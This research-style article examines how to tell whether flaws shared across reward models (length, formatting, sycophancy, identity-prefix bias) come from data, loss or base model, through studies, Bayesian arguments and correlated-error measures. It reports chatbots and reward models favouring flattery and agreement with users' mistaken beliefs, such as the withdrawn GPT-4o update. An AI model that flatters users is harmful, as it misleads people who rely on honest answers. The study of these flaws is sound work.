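# Data, loss or model: how to find the source of a flaw that appears in every reward model

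## What goes into a reward model, and where can a flaw enter?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number scoring the answer's quality. Chatbot developers use reward models because nobody can write down a rule for what makes an answer good, but most people can pick the better of two answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these choices to train a language model. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions, then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and finally adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher scores. A finished reward model has other uses, such as picking the best of several answers.

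Reward models tend to go wrong in similar ways. Many give higher scores to longer answers, to answers with bullet points and bold type, or to answers that agree with the user, and researchers keep finding these faults in reward models that started from different language models. If the faults have a common cause, it could be the data, since many open reward models learn from overlapping public datasets. It could also be the training loss, which most of them share, or the underlying language models, which resemble one another. A developer who pays for cleaner comparisons will gain little if the fault lies in the loss.

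### From comparisons to scores

The training data consist of preference pairs, each with one prompt, two answers, and a label that marks one answer as chosen and the other as rejected. The label may come from a person or another AI system.

The network starts as a base model, a language model already trained to predict text on a very large corpus. A language model produces probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word), so developers need a readout, a way to get a score from it. Lambert describes the standard readout as a single linear layer. The network's hidden state at the last token of the answer is a long list of numbers computed from the whole text. The layer multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results. Developers then usually train the model for one pass through the preference pairs, because further passes risk overfitting.

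The loss that guides this training goes back to a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It supposes that every answer has a hidden positive strength, and that the chance of a judge picking answer A over answer B is A's share of the total:

P(A beats B) = strength(A) / (strength(A) + strength(B))

If the strength of an answer is e raised to the power of its score s, the same formula becomes the logistic function of the gap between the scores:

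P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap)), where gap = s(A) − s(B)

Equal scores give a 50% predicted preference for A. A lead of 1 for A gives 1 / (1 + 0.37), or 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. The Bradley-Terry loss for a preference pair is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the formula gives the chosen answer. The loss is 0.31 when the chosen answer leads by 1 and 1.31 when it trails by 1. Training changes the network's weights to lower the average loss over all pairs.

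The predicted preference depends only on the gap between the two scores. If two answers score 2 and 1, adding 100 to both multiplies each strength by e^100, which cancels, and the predicted preference stays at 73%. Both answers in a pair belong to the same prompt, so one could add a different constant for every prompt without changing the loss. The preference data therefore fix the scores only up to a constant for each prompt, as Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) point out in their formal treatment of reward learning, *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. A score of 4.5 means nothing by itself, and the loss gives no reason to compare it with a score for another prompt, so evidence of a flaw has to come from gaps between answers to the same prompt.

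### What counts as a flaw

A flaw is a measurable, systematic departure of the scores from a stated standard. The standard must be stated first because longer answers are often better, and a reward model that ignored length altogether could be worse for it. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) sets an explicit standard for length. It uses a set of grade-school maths problems, each with an incorrect answer (184 words on average), a concise correct answer (171 words) and a padded correct answer (477 words). Length may affect the scores, but a reward model should pick the correct answer over the incorrect one equally often whether the correct one is concise or padded. An older reward model built on the base model DeBERTa failed by rewarding the padding. Several recent ones failed the other way, marking padded answers down so much that incorrect answers outscored them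 more often than they outscored concise ones. The developers of these recent models had curated the training data to remove length bias, and seem to have overcorrected.

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) illustrates ordinary length bias with a sentence about Schrödinger's cat. A reward model gave 4.48 to a version that correctly linked the cat to quantum superposition, and 4.47 to a version that wrongly replaced "superposition" with "entanglement". Adding a closing clause about the paradoxes of quantum mechanics to the wrong version raised its score to 4.66, above the correct version's score.

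Style bias is the same kind of fault as length bias, but it concerns formatting or manner. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with two answers on the benefits of exercise. One names heart health, stronger bones and better mood in a plain sentence, and the other puts them in a numbered list. A reward model has a style bias if it systematically scores the list higher when readers see no improvement.

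Sycophancy means affirming what the user believes even when the facts or sound judgement contradict it. A typical test adds a line to a factual question, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", where X is wrong. The reward model then scores two answers, one that confirms X and one that corrects it. It is sycophantic on that prompt if it gives the confirmation the higher score.

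Single examples are weak evidence, and correlations across ordinary answers are not much better, because long answers also tend to have more lists, more detail and more correct content. Researchers therefore use counterfactual pairs, which are two versions of one answer that differ, as nearly as possible, in a single feature. Bharadwaj and colleagues had a language model rewrite each answer to strengthen one feature, for instance by adding jargon. The model also tends to make other, unintended changes, so they had it rewrite the result again, back towards the original, and compared the two rewritten versions. Both contain the unintended changes, so the effects of those changes should roughly cancel.

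They then computed a skew rate, the share of pairs in which the altered answer scores higher, and a miscalibration rate, the share in which the reward model disagrees with the majority of three human judges. The two rates can differ widely. The models in the study favoured the list version in 89.5% of pairs, but people mostly favoured it too, so the models went against the human majority on only about 15% of those pairs. For jargon and vagueness, the miscalibration rate passed 50%. The preference for lists therefore had the highest skew rate they singled out, but was the mildest of the five faults they tested when judged against human preference.

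In another version of the test, *DynaCF* (2026) takes an existing preference pair, strips the chosen answer of formatting, padding or tone, and records how much its score lead over the rejected answer changes and whether the order flips. The cleanest pairs need no rewriting. In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) put either "I am a woman." or "I am a man." in front of the same answer. An unbiased reward model should favour each version half the time, but one they had trained on legal advice from Reddit favoured the "woman" version about 90% of the time.

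### Setting style against correctness

Much of the work on style bias reports results on RM-Bench, the source of the cat example. The benchmark covers chat, code, maths and safety. Each prompt has a correct (or safe) answer and a flawed one, each written in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold type. Pairing every style of the correct answer with every style of the flawed one gives nine comparisons, which fall into three splits.

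| Split | Style of the two answers | Effect of a taste for long, formatted text |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | The correct answer is the more elaborate | Helps |
| Normal | Both have the same style | Makes no difference |
| Hard | The flawed answer is the more elaborate | Hurts |

A reward model that ignored style would do about equally well on Easy, Normal and Hard, so the drop from Easy to Hard measures the flaw. Guessing gives 50%. The reward model with the best overall average in 2024 scored 89.0% on Easy, 74.7% on Normal and 46.6% on Hard. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) reports much the same pattern for a reward model trained from Google's Gemma 2 9B on a public 2024 dataset, which scored 87.6%, 70.6% and 42.4%. Newer reward models trained on about 26 million curated pairs are much less affected by style. Some models do better on Hard than on Easy. In the 2024 tests,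 a model called SOLAR scored 57.5% on Easy and 69.4% on Hard, which suggests that it favors plain, short answers.

However, RM-Bench changes several features of an answer along with its style. In the chat portion, the concise correct answers average 40 tokens and the formatted flawed ones 489, so the concise answers also leave out a good deal of content. Even formatting plain text adds length, with the correct safety answers growing from 172 tokens to 385. A low Hard score means that something about elaborate answers outweighs correctness, but it could be the length, the formatting or the extra detail.

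### Where a flaw could come from

Developers make at least six separable choices on the way to a reward model, and a flaw could enter through any of them.

| Component | A common choice | An alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | The person who wrote the prompt judges the answers | Someone else judges them |
| Sampling of pairs | Whatever answers the models produced | Answers matched for length |
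| Loss | Bradley-Terry | A variant that demands a wider gap for strong preferences |
| Readout | Linear layer on the last hidden state | Ratio of the answer's probabilities under two language models |
| Network structure | A decoder, which reads left to right | An encoder-decoder, or more layers |
| Pretraining of the base model | One developer's text corpus and tokenizer | Another's |

Labels and sampling are both part of "the data", but either can be flawed without the other. A labeller may like flattery. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this bias is stronger when the author of a prompt also labels the answers, because someone with a mistaken belief will tend to choose the answer that agrees with it. Sampling can mislead even if every label is sound. When the better answers in a dataset happen to be longer, length predicts the label, and a network can lower its loss by tracking length.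 Wang and colleagues cite earlier counts in which the longer answer was chosen in 56 to 63% of pairs across open preference datasets. Shapira and colleagues also point out that a reward model cannot learn whether agreement is better than correction by comparing two answers that both agree with the user; it needs pairs in which one answer agrees and the other corrects.

The loss reduces every comparison to a single score per answer, which can distort preferences that such scores can't represent. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that the pretrained base model affects the scores even when the preference data and training procedure are identical.

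Papers often report that a flaw appears "across architectures", but their experiments usually don't isolate the effect of architecture. The seven architectures in the study by Kumar and colleagues are seven base models: OPT-350M, Flan-T5-large, GPT-J-6B, Falcon-7B, Llama 7B, and Llama 2 in its 7B and 13B sizes. Between OPT-350M and the 13B Llama 2, the number of parameters grows almost fortyfold, and the tokenizer, the pretraining text and the details of the network's design also change. Flan-T5 is an encoder-decoder, but it also had its own pretraining and instruction tuning, so a difference between it and Llama could not be attributed to its structure. The two Llama 2 models come closest to differing only in size. Fein and colleagues likewise write that length bias varies "by architecture", although their DeBERTa model differs from the newer ones in its preference data as well as its base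 model.

### What it means to blame a component

Attributing a flaw to a component is a counterfactual claim that the flaw would shrink if only that component were changed to a specified alternative. More than one component can meet this test. Wang and colleagues treat style bias as a joint product of the data, in which surface features do predict the labels, and of a learning process that produced a model that exploits them. Changing either might remove most of the bias, so the percentages attributed to each need not add up to 100. The effect of changing one component may also depend on how another is set, which statisticians call an interaction.

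A change to one component can reduce a flaw that came from another. Fein and colleagues located a direction in the hidden state that separates long answers from short ones and deleted it before the readout. In the DeBERTa model, the correlation between length and score on a separate benchmark fell from 0.61 to 0.07. Technically they changed the readout, but deleting length information would reduce length bias wherever it came from. Bharadwaj and colleagues changed the data by adding preference pairs in which the padded, flattering or vague version was labelled "rejected", and average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Those pairs could also have trained out a habit that the network picked up in pretraining. Both results are useful as repairs, but a better test of a flaw's origin uses an alternative that someone might have chosen without the flaw in mind, such as a different group of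 labellers or another off-the-shelf loss.

### Why the finished chatbot is a poor witness

A wordy or flattering chatbot does not prove that its reward model was at fault, because reinforcement learning can add flaws of its own. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) showed this for a popular algorithm called GRPO. GRPO samples a group of answers to each question, makes the tokens of above-average answers more likely and those of below-average answers less likely, and divides each answer's contribution by its length. A penalty of 1 for a wrong answer is therefore 0.01 per token if the answer has 100 tokens, but only 0.001 if it has 1,000. Because long wrong answers are penalised less per token, the language model drifts towards them. No reward model was involved, since the rewards came from a rule that checked the final answer to a maths problem. When Liu,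 Chen and colleagues removed the division by length, along with a second normalisation step, wrong answers stopped growing steadily longer.

*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) also traces the distortion to the normalisation, not the rewards. It is less clear how much the distortion matters. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the bias has a small effect in GRPO, because right and wrong answers roughly balance out in an update, and is more pronounced in a related algorithm, GSPO.

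A similar complication arose with sycophancy in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The company withdrew the update within days because it flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) gave the early assessment that several changes had combined to cause the problem, though each had looked beneficial by itself. One was a new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. If the assessment is right, the primary reward signal had been keeping sycophancy in check until the changes together weakened that signal.

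The algebra in Shapira and colleagues' paper shows why chatbots trained against the same reward model can differ widely in sycophancy. Under light optimisation, the change in how often a chatbot agrees with a false belief is roughly the strength of the optimisation, times the average score gap between agreeing and correcting answers, times p(1 − p), where p is how often the chatbot agreed before training. For the same reward model, the agreement rate therefore changes about 25 times as much in a chatbot that starts at 50% as in one that starts at 1%.

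Testing the reward model directly, on answers fixed in advance, avoids this problem. For each prompt that contained a user's mistake, Shapira and colleagues generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts.

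## What does it show when different models share the same flaw?

When several reward models share a flaw, researchers often look for its cause in what else the models have in common. Fein and colleagues tested three reward models that share a training pipeline but start from different base models, to see how far a bias depends on the base model. Kumar and colleagues used a similar design but drew a bolder conclusion. They trained seven base models on the same Reddit data, found a strong bias in all seven, and concluded that it comes largely from the data. The agreement among the seven models does little to support that conclusion, though much of it may be right. Better evidence comes from another part of the study, where they changed the dataset.

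### The prefix experiment

The training data came from legaladvice, a Reddit forum where people describe a legal problem and others reply. Researchers at Stanford had turned the replies into preference pairs, 21,170 of them in the training set, by looking at votes. If a reply appeared later than another and still had the higher score, they labelled it as chosen. (An earlier reply might lead only because more people had seen it.)

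The reward models in the study differ from standard ones only in scoring both answers together. The network reads the prompt and both answers as a single text, with the answers marked Response 1 and Response 2, and gives the whole text a score. Kumar and colleagues then swap the answers and score the text again. The model prefers answer A if the text scores higher with A first. The loss is the Bradley-Terry loss, but it compares the scores of the two orderings instead of the scores of two separate answers.

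They tested the prefixes "I am a woman.", "I am a man.", "I am black.", "I am white." and "I am hispanic.", as well as no prefix. They used two measures.

The winrate deviation compares an answer with itself. Both copies have the same text and differ only in the prefix:

winrate deviation = (share of answers for which prefix 1 beats prefix 2) − 0.5

A value of 0 means no preference, and 0.5 means that prefix 1 always wins.

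The accuracy deviation is the change in how often the model picks the chosen answer in the real preference pairs when one prefix is added to the chosen answer and another to the rejected one.

The reward model that favoured "woman" over "man" about 90% of the time started from Llama 2 7B. It also preferred the "woman" prefix to no prefix on 98.8% of answers, and the "man" prefix to no prefix on 93.0%. Its accuracy, normally 79%, fell by 18 percentage points when the rejected answer began with "I am a woman." and the chosen answer had no prefix. Accuracy changed by less than half a point when both answers had the same prefix, so the drop comes from the difference in prefixes, not from the extra words.

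The second measure matters because a winrate counts wins and ignores margins. Two copies of one answer differ only in the prefix, so even a tiny but consistent bias will decide almost every comparison. The fall in accuracy shows that the bias was large enough to outweigh the difference between two real answers in at least 18% of the pairs.

### Seven base models, one dataset

Kumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with the other six base models, tuning the learning rate for each and training for one pass through the data. They averaged the size of the deviations over all pairs of prefixes.

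| Base model | Accuracy without prefixes | Winrate deviation, gender | Accuracy deviation, gender | Winrate deviation, race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-350M | 70.6% | 0.439 | 4.2 points | 0.322 |
| Flan-T5-large | 79.5% | 0.479 | 11.0 points | 0.484 |
| GPT-J-6B | 79.5% | 0.417 | 13.9 points | 0.380 |
| Falcon-7B | 79.4% | 0.364 | 6.2 points | 0.333 |
| Llama 7B | 79.1% | 0.454 | 9.6 points | 0.409 |
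| Llama 2 7B | 79.1% | 0.441 | 5.3 points | 0.366 |
| Llama 2 13B | 81.9% | 0.374 | 5.8 points | 0.335 |

The gender winrate deviations run from 0.364 to 0.479 out of a possible 0.5, but much of this reflects a preference for identity statements in general. The high values therefore don't establish that every model has a severe gender bias. Two of the three comparisons behind each average set an identity statement against no statement. A model that always preferred either statement to none, and had no preference between "woman" and "man", would average (0.5 + 0.5 + 0) / 3 = 0.333. Falcon-7B's 0.364 could come from a deviation of only 0.09 between "woman" and "man", which is a split of 59 to 41.

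The averages also don't show which group a model favoured, so seven models could have similar figures even if some favoured women and others men. A separate analysis shows the direction, but it leaves out OPT-350M because of its low accuracy. In the six remaining models, "woman" scored higher than both "man" and no prefix, on legaladvice and on three other Reddit forums. The order for race was less regular, but it tended to be black, Hispanic, white, and then no prefix.

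So the bias runs in the same direction across the models, but the amount of harm it does varies, with the average accuracy deviation for gender differing more than threefold between models. GPT-J-6B has the largest accuracy deviation, although its winrate deviation is slightly below average.

### Before training, and on other data

Kumar and colleagues considered two likely sources of the bias, the base model and the dataset. To examine the base models before any preference training, they gave each one the same text with two answers, followed by an unfinished sentence whose next word should be the number of the better response, and compared the probabilities of "1" and "2". Every base model had its own preferences, which stayed much the same across datasets. For example, Flan-T5-large strongly preferred "white" to "hispanic", while Falcon-7B preferred "hispanic". After training on Reddit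 data, the models favoured the same prefixes, "woman" and "black".

This convergence is good evidence against a cause peculiar to one base model. The comparison is imperfect, because the readout changed along with the training, from token probabilities to a trained layer that outputs a score. Models also don't always converge. Christian and colleagues found that a difference between Llama and Gemma reward models persisted after training on more than 630,000 preference pairs, using a method designed to preserve the base model's language abilities.

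A bigger difficulty is that "training" includes more than the data. Every model was trained on the same Reddit pairs, but also with the same loss and the same two-answer template. Kumar and colleagues write that the biases are "primarily introduced during the training process", and in their conclusions that they "largely originate from the training datasets". The fact that the models share these biases supports the first claim, but establishing the second requires ruling out the rest of the training process.

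Their experiment with other data partly does this. They trained reward models on an Anthropic dataset in which people compared an AI assistant's answers, and kept the loss and the template the same.

| Prefixes | Order of preference, Reddit data | Order of preference, Anthropic data |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | Woman, man, none | None, then woman, with man level or slightly behind |
| Race | Black, Hispanic, white, none (a tendency) | None and white about level, then Hispanic, then black (noisy) |

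The no-prefix condition went from last place to first, and the order of the racial groups reversed. The preference for "woman" over "man" did not reverse, although it may have weakened.

A reward model from outside the study leans towards men. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, tested the public reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, which was also trained with the Bradley-Terry loss but on different data. They scored identical answers under two versions of a prompt that differed only in the race or gender of the person it described. The answer got the higher score under the male version in 73.8% of comparisons and under the white version in 69.0%. This can't be counted as a second reversal alongside the Reddit results, because the identity is in the prompt here and not in the answer. The Bradley-Terry loss leaves a constant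 for each prompt undetermined, so training did not constrain whether one prompt would get steadily higher scores than another. The result therefore shows little more than that Bradley-Terry training does not always end in a preference for women.

Kumar and colleagues tried a repair on Llama 2 7B. For each preference pair, they added three copies with randomly chosen prefixes in front of the answers and kept the original label. The retrained model had almost no preference between "woman" and "man". Prefixes lowered its accuracy far less than before, and its overall accuracy barely fell. Copies with racial prefixes also reduced the effect of the gender prefixes. As with other repairs, the repair's success is only weak evidence of where the bias came from.

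### What the agreement does to the odds

Bayes' rule can show how much the agreement should count. In its odds form, the rule takes the prior odds, meaning the odds of one explanation against another before the evidence, and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability of the evidence under the first explanation divided by its probability under the second.

Suppose all seven models favour the same gender. The Reddit data might cause the preference, the loss might cause it whatever the data, or each base model might have its own leaning from pretraining and the seven leanings might happen to coincide. If each base model is equally likely to lean either way, independently of the others, the chance that all seven lean the same way is 2 × (1/2)^7, or 1 in 64. If either the data or the loss were the cause, agreement would be likely, say with probability 0.9. The starting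 probabilities below are invented for this example.

| Explanation | Probability before | Chance of agreement | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 50% | 0.9 | 0.450 | 71% |
| Loss | 20% | 0.9 | 0.180 | 28% |
| Separate leanings | 30% | 0.016 | 0.005 | 1% |

The agreement of the seven models raises the probability of the data explanation from 50% to 71%, but it raises the probability of the loss explanation by the same factor. The odds of data against loss stay at 2.5 to 1 because the likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.9 = 1. MIT's *Bayesian Updating* (2014) gives the general rule that data with a likelihood ratio of 1 provide no evidence either way. A researcher who had considered only the base model and the dataset would take the rise to 71% as strong confirmation of the data explanation.

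More models would not help distinguish between the first two explanations. If each model has a 0.9 chance of showing the bias under either explanation, the chance that all seven show it is 0.9^7, or 0.48, under both, so the ratio remains 1, as it would with seventy models. The agreement does rule out the third explanation, but only if we treat the base models as independent, which is a generous assumption given how much pretraining text they probably share.

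The two figures don't both have to be 0.9. Someone with reason to think that a flaw caused by the loss would appear in some base models but not others could give the loss a lower figure, and the agreement between models would then favour the data as the cause. Kumar and colleagues give no such reason, because they did not consider the loss as a possible cause.

### Agreement and difference

The weakness is old. In *A System of Logic* (1843), the philosopher John Stuart Mill described several methods for finding causes, two of which match the two halves of the prefix study. The method of agreement is to collect cases where an effect occurs and look for the only circumstance they share. The method of difference is to compare a case where the effect occurs with a case where it doesn't, when the two differ in only one circumstance.

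Comparing the seven base models applies the method of agreement, but the models have too much in common for it to isolate the cause of the flaw. They share the Reddit replies, the votes, the loss, the template and the single pass through the data. In Mill's parallel from physics, the earth and the sun are both present whenever a pendulum swings, so observing more pendulums can't show which of them causes the swinging.

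Mill also points out that one effect can have different causes in different cases. Flan-T5-large might have picked up a preference for "woman" from its instruction tuning and Falcon-7B from the Reddit votes. This becomes less likely as the number of varied cases grows, because each would need a separate cause, and Mill considers this the only reason the number of cases matters. Once coincidence is ruled out, more cases of the same kind add nothing, and one case that lacks a circumstance shared by all the others is more useful than any number of cases that have it.

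Training on Anthropic's data instead of the Reddit data keeps everything else the same, so it comes close to the method of difference. Suppose the preference has a 50% chance of reversing on a new dataset if the data caused it, and a 5% chance if the loss did. A reversal would then raise the odds of data against loss from 2.5:1 to 25:1. The exact numbers are again invented, but testing one new dataset changes the odds tenfold, whereas testing seven base models did not change them.

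The method of difference applies only to the results that changed, though. The preference for identity statements over none reversed, as did the order of the racial groups, so the data are the first cause to suspect for both. But the reward models remained sensitive to prefixes, with accuracy on Anthropic's full dataset shifting by around 10% on average, and "woman" still did at least as well as "man". For these two findings, the second dataset only adds another case of agreement, and anything the two experiments share could still be the cause.

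The two datasets also differ in many ways at once. Stanford's replies were written by people on Reddit, and Anthropic's by a language model. Stanford's labels come from public votes, where a high score can attract more votes, while Anthropic's come from individual judges. Each Stanford example is a single question and reply, while Anthropic's are longer conversations. Switching datasets can therefore point to the data as the source of a flaw, but it can't show whether the labels or the choice of answers is responsible.

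*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) found the same contrast between agreement and difference when it tested 16 finished reward models on pairs of sentences, one that fits a stereotype and one that goes against it. On gender, 12 models significantly preferred the stereotype and none preferred the opposite. On race, seven preferred the stereotype and seven the opposite. The paper takes this to mean that current preference data correct for racial stereotypes but not for gender stereotypes. The split on race shows that nothing common to all 16 models determines by itself which way a model leans. The agreement on gender, however, could come from anything the models share, which may include a loss and similar pretraining as well as similar data.

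### A cause in data that may hardly contain the phrase

"I am a woman." is an odd way to begin a reply about an unpaid deposit, and Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that their prefixes do not reflect how people usually write. The legal-advice data may contain the sentence a few times or not at all, so it is unclear what it means to say that a preference for it comes from the data.

Taken literally, this would mean that replies with this sentence won more votes than replies without it. Anyone with the dataset could check this by counting, but Kumar and colleagues argue from how the trained models behave instead. If the sentence is as rare as it seems, a literal association is unlikely to have produced such a strong preference in a single pass through the data. The preference also doesn't look like voters favouring people like themselves, because Reddit's users are disproportionately male,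 according to Stanford's documentation.

More plausibly, the votes reward something broader, such as speaking from personal experience, and the network extends this to sentences that were rare in its training data. That would explain why every identity statement scored higher than no statement on Reddit. It would also fit the reversal on Anthropic's data, where Kumar and colleagues suggest that a human-sounding opening is out of place before a machine-written answer. Finally, it would explain why training on random racial prefixes also weakened the effect of the gender prefixes. That should not happen if the network had learned a separate fact about each sentence.

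But if this is what happened, the data are only part of the cause. A network that has learned to favour personal experience will prefer "I am a woman." to "I am a man." only if it associates the first more strongly with personal experience, and that association presumably comes from pretraining. If the base models have similar associations, they will converge on the same preference even though nothing in the votes concerns gender. Different data would remove the preference, and a different base model might too.

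It is also possible that the data leave the matter open. The winrate test compares two copies of the same answer, with an unusual sentence in front of one or both. Real preference pairs don't look like this, so training may have done little to constrain the scores for such texts. The repaired model provides some evidence for this. It markedly favoured answers with no prefix, which the added labels did not teach it, because the added prefixes fell at random on chosen and rejected answers. Kumar and colleagues see this preference as a sign that the model had learned to recognise irrelevant information.

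### How far the conclusion holds

The best argument for a data cause, which Kumar and colleagues don't make, is that the Bradley-Terry loss contains nothing about women, men or any other subject. It depends only on the gap between two scores, and if someone swapped the labels on every pair, the same loss would push the scores in the opposite direction. It cannot favour "woman" over "man" unless the preference pairs or the base model supply a difference for it to act on. The base models had different preferences before training and similar ones afterwards, so the pairs are the most likely source of the bias's direction. The reversal on Anthropic's data also supports this. Together, these points make it very unlikely that the loss alone produced the bias.

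The best argument against the conclusion is that a loss can affect the strength of a flaw without determining its direction. Perhaps the Reddit votes slightly favour personal statements, and the loss, or the template that sets both answers side by side, amplifies this into a winrate of 98.8%. An explanation like this, in which the data interact with another component, predicts both agreement among the seven base models and a reversal when the dataset changes. The pure data explanation predicts both equally well, so the likelihood ratio between the two explanations is about 1 and the study cannot distinguish them.

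If the bias in the votes is large, the developer's remedy is to collect different votes. If it is small and training magnifies it, any dataset collected from people will have some bias of that size, and cleaning the data will take a long time and help only modestly.

The study shows that, with this loss and this template, the choice of dataset determines whether a reward model scores identity statements favorably or unfavorably. The evidence that the dataset is the source is weaker for the preference for women over men, the result that attracts the most attention, because that preference appeared with both datasets. Every model in the study was trained with the same loss, so the results don't show whether the same Reddit pairs would have produced as strong a bias with a different one.

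## Do agreeing models count as independent evidence?

If the leanings of seven base models were as independent as coin tosses, all seven would lean the same way only once in 64 times. But four of the seven models in the prefix study came from one company, Meta, and all seven are transformers, the network design behind nearly every current language model. If what they share gave them the same leaning, their agreement may be little stronger as evidence than one or two independent tests.

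### Why base models resemble one another

Developers pretrain on crawls of the public web, so the same pages end up in most training sets. Many developers then tune their models on text or preference labels from another company's model, following recipes shared through papers and open code. They also use the same public benchmarks to choose between candidate models, which presumably favours models with similar strengths and gaps.

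*RoPoLL* (2026) compared 13 language models acting as judges of other models' answers. The average correlation between pairs of judges was 0.49 on two datasets with human labels and 0.71 on UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labelled. The paper attributes the gap to the GPT-4 labels, though the datasets differ in other ways too.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions were similar, with correlations from 0.74 to 0.82. It suggests overlapping web text, similar tuning and the common transformer design as reasons. Part of the correlation comes from how the paper measures error, which is the forecast minus the outcome. Three forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors even if they shared no training data.

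### How many tests are seven models worth?

A formula from survey sampling gives a rough answer. Pollsters need it because ten people from one household tell them less than ten strangers would. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, derive it for reward models. Suppose n models have errors with the same variance σ², and the correlation between any two errors is ρ. The variance of their average error is then

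σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

The average of m independent models would have an error variance of σ² / m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent replications:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Seven models with a correlation of 0.6 therefore count as 7 / (1 + 6 × 0.6) = 7 / 4.6, or about 1.5, independent models. As n grows, m approaches 1/ρ, so no number of models with that correlation can count as more than 1.67 independent ones.

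| Correlation | Worth of 7 models | Worth of 70 models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 70 |
| 0.2 | 3.2 | 4.7 |
| 0.4 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The formula assumes that all the errors have the same variance and that the average weights each model equally. The correlation can differ between pairs, because using the mean correlation over all pairs gives the same variance. The result describes only how noisy the average is, not the probability that all seven models lean the same way, which the coin-toss calculation requires.

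Two imaginary cases show that seven models can have the same pairwise correlation but all agree at different rates. In the first, there is a 60% chance that a single coin toss decides all seven leanings, and otherwise each leaning is decided by its own toss. Any two leanings have a correlation of 0.6, and all seven agree 61% of the time. In the second, each model separately has a 77.5% chance of following a common toss, and otherwise follows its own. The correlation is again 0.6 (0.775 squared), but all seven agree only 43% of the time.

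Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that correlations between pairs of models cannot determine how often a whole group fails together. Chen also tested 67 models on 330 maths problems. All 67 failed on the same 5.2% of the problems, whereas a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. The observed figure is based on only 17 problems.

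The earlier Bayesian calculation treated the seven models as independent, and the probability that the flaw came from a pretraining leaning fell from 30% to 1%. With the hypothetical agreement chances of 43% and 61%, it falls only to 17% and 22%, respectively. Kumar and colleagues found that their base models had different preferences before training, which counts against a shared leaning, but the models could still share associations that affect the scores only after training.

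### Measuring shared errors

The value of 0.6 was only an example, but researchers have measured how often language models make the same mistakes. The largest study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), counted how often two models picked the same wrong option when both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly. Across 349 models and 12,032 questions from one public leaderboard, this happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% if models chose among the wrong options at random. On a second leaderboard, with 71 models, the figures were 60% and 33%.

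On the first leaderboard, sharing a developer raised models' agreement on errors by about 7 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by about 8. Most of the agreement above chance therefore remained when models shared neither. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even after allowing for developer and architecture.

However, some wrong options are more tempting than others, so random choice underestimates how often independent models would give the same wrong answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed on a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time, often because one wrong option was especially tempting. Such agreement may reflect the question more than the models' training. A badly written test of length bias could make reward models agree in the same way.

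Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for accuracy, since two good models will agree on many answers simply by being right. Their measure is

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that two models would give the same answer if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. Chance agreement is the agreement expected from two independent models with the same average probability of being right. One study divided 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same band. Similarity rose with accuracy, and harder questions explained little of the rise. Chance agreement still assumes that all wrong options are equally likely to be chosen, so this measure shares the weakness of the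 simpler count.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) avoided the problem by recording only whether each judge was right. Nine language models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another on 1,000 items, each labelled by 100 people. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine judges worth 2.2 independent votes. Shared difficulty explained only a small part of this correlation, because the average fell to 0.06 when Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items of similar difficulty for people. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one.

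Choosing models from different companies helped little. The three most correlated pairs in Kohli's panel each combined models from different companies, and keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the panel's worth to 1.9. Kohli attributes this to the best judges' tendency to fail on the same hard items. Family mattered more in *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check product labels. Correlations there were 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them.

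Afrin and Shihab's audit is closer to this question because it used reward models to score candidate answers. Two were built on DeBERTa, one on Gemma 2B and one on Mistral 7B.

| Panel | Models | Average correlation of errors | Independent votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, sentence pairs | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Kohli, preference pairs | 9 | 0.44 | 2.0 |
| *SynthAVE*, product labels | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
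| Afrin and Shihab, reward models | 4 | 0.52 to 0.56 (implied) | 1.5 to 1.6 |

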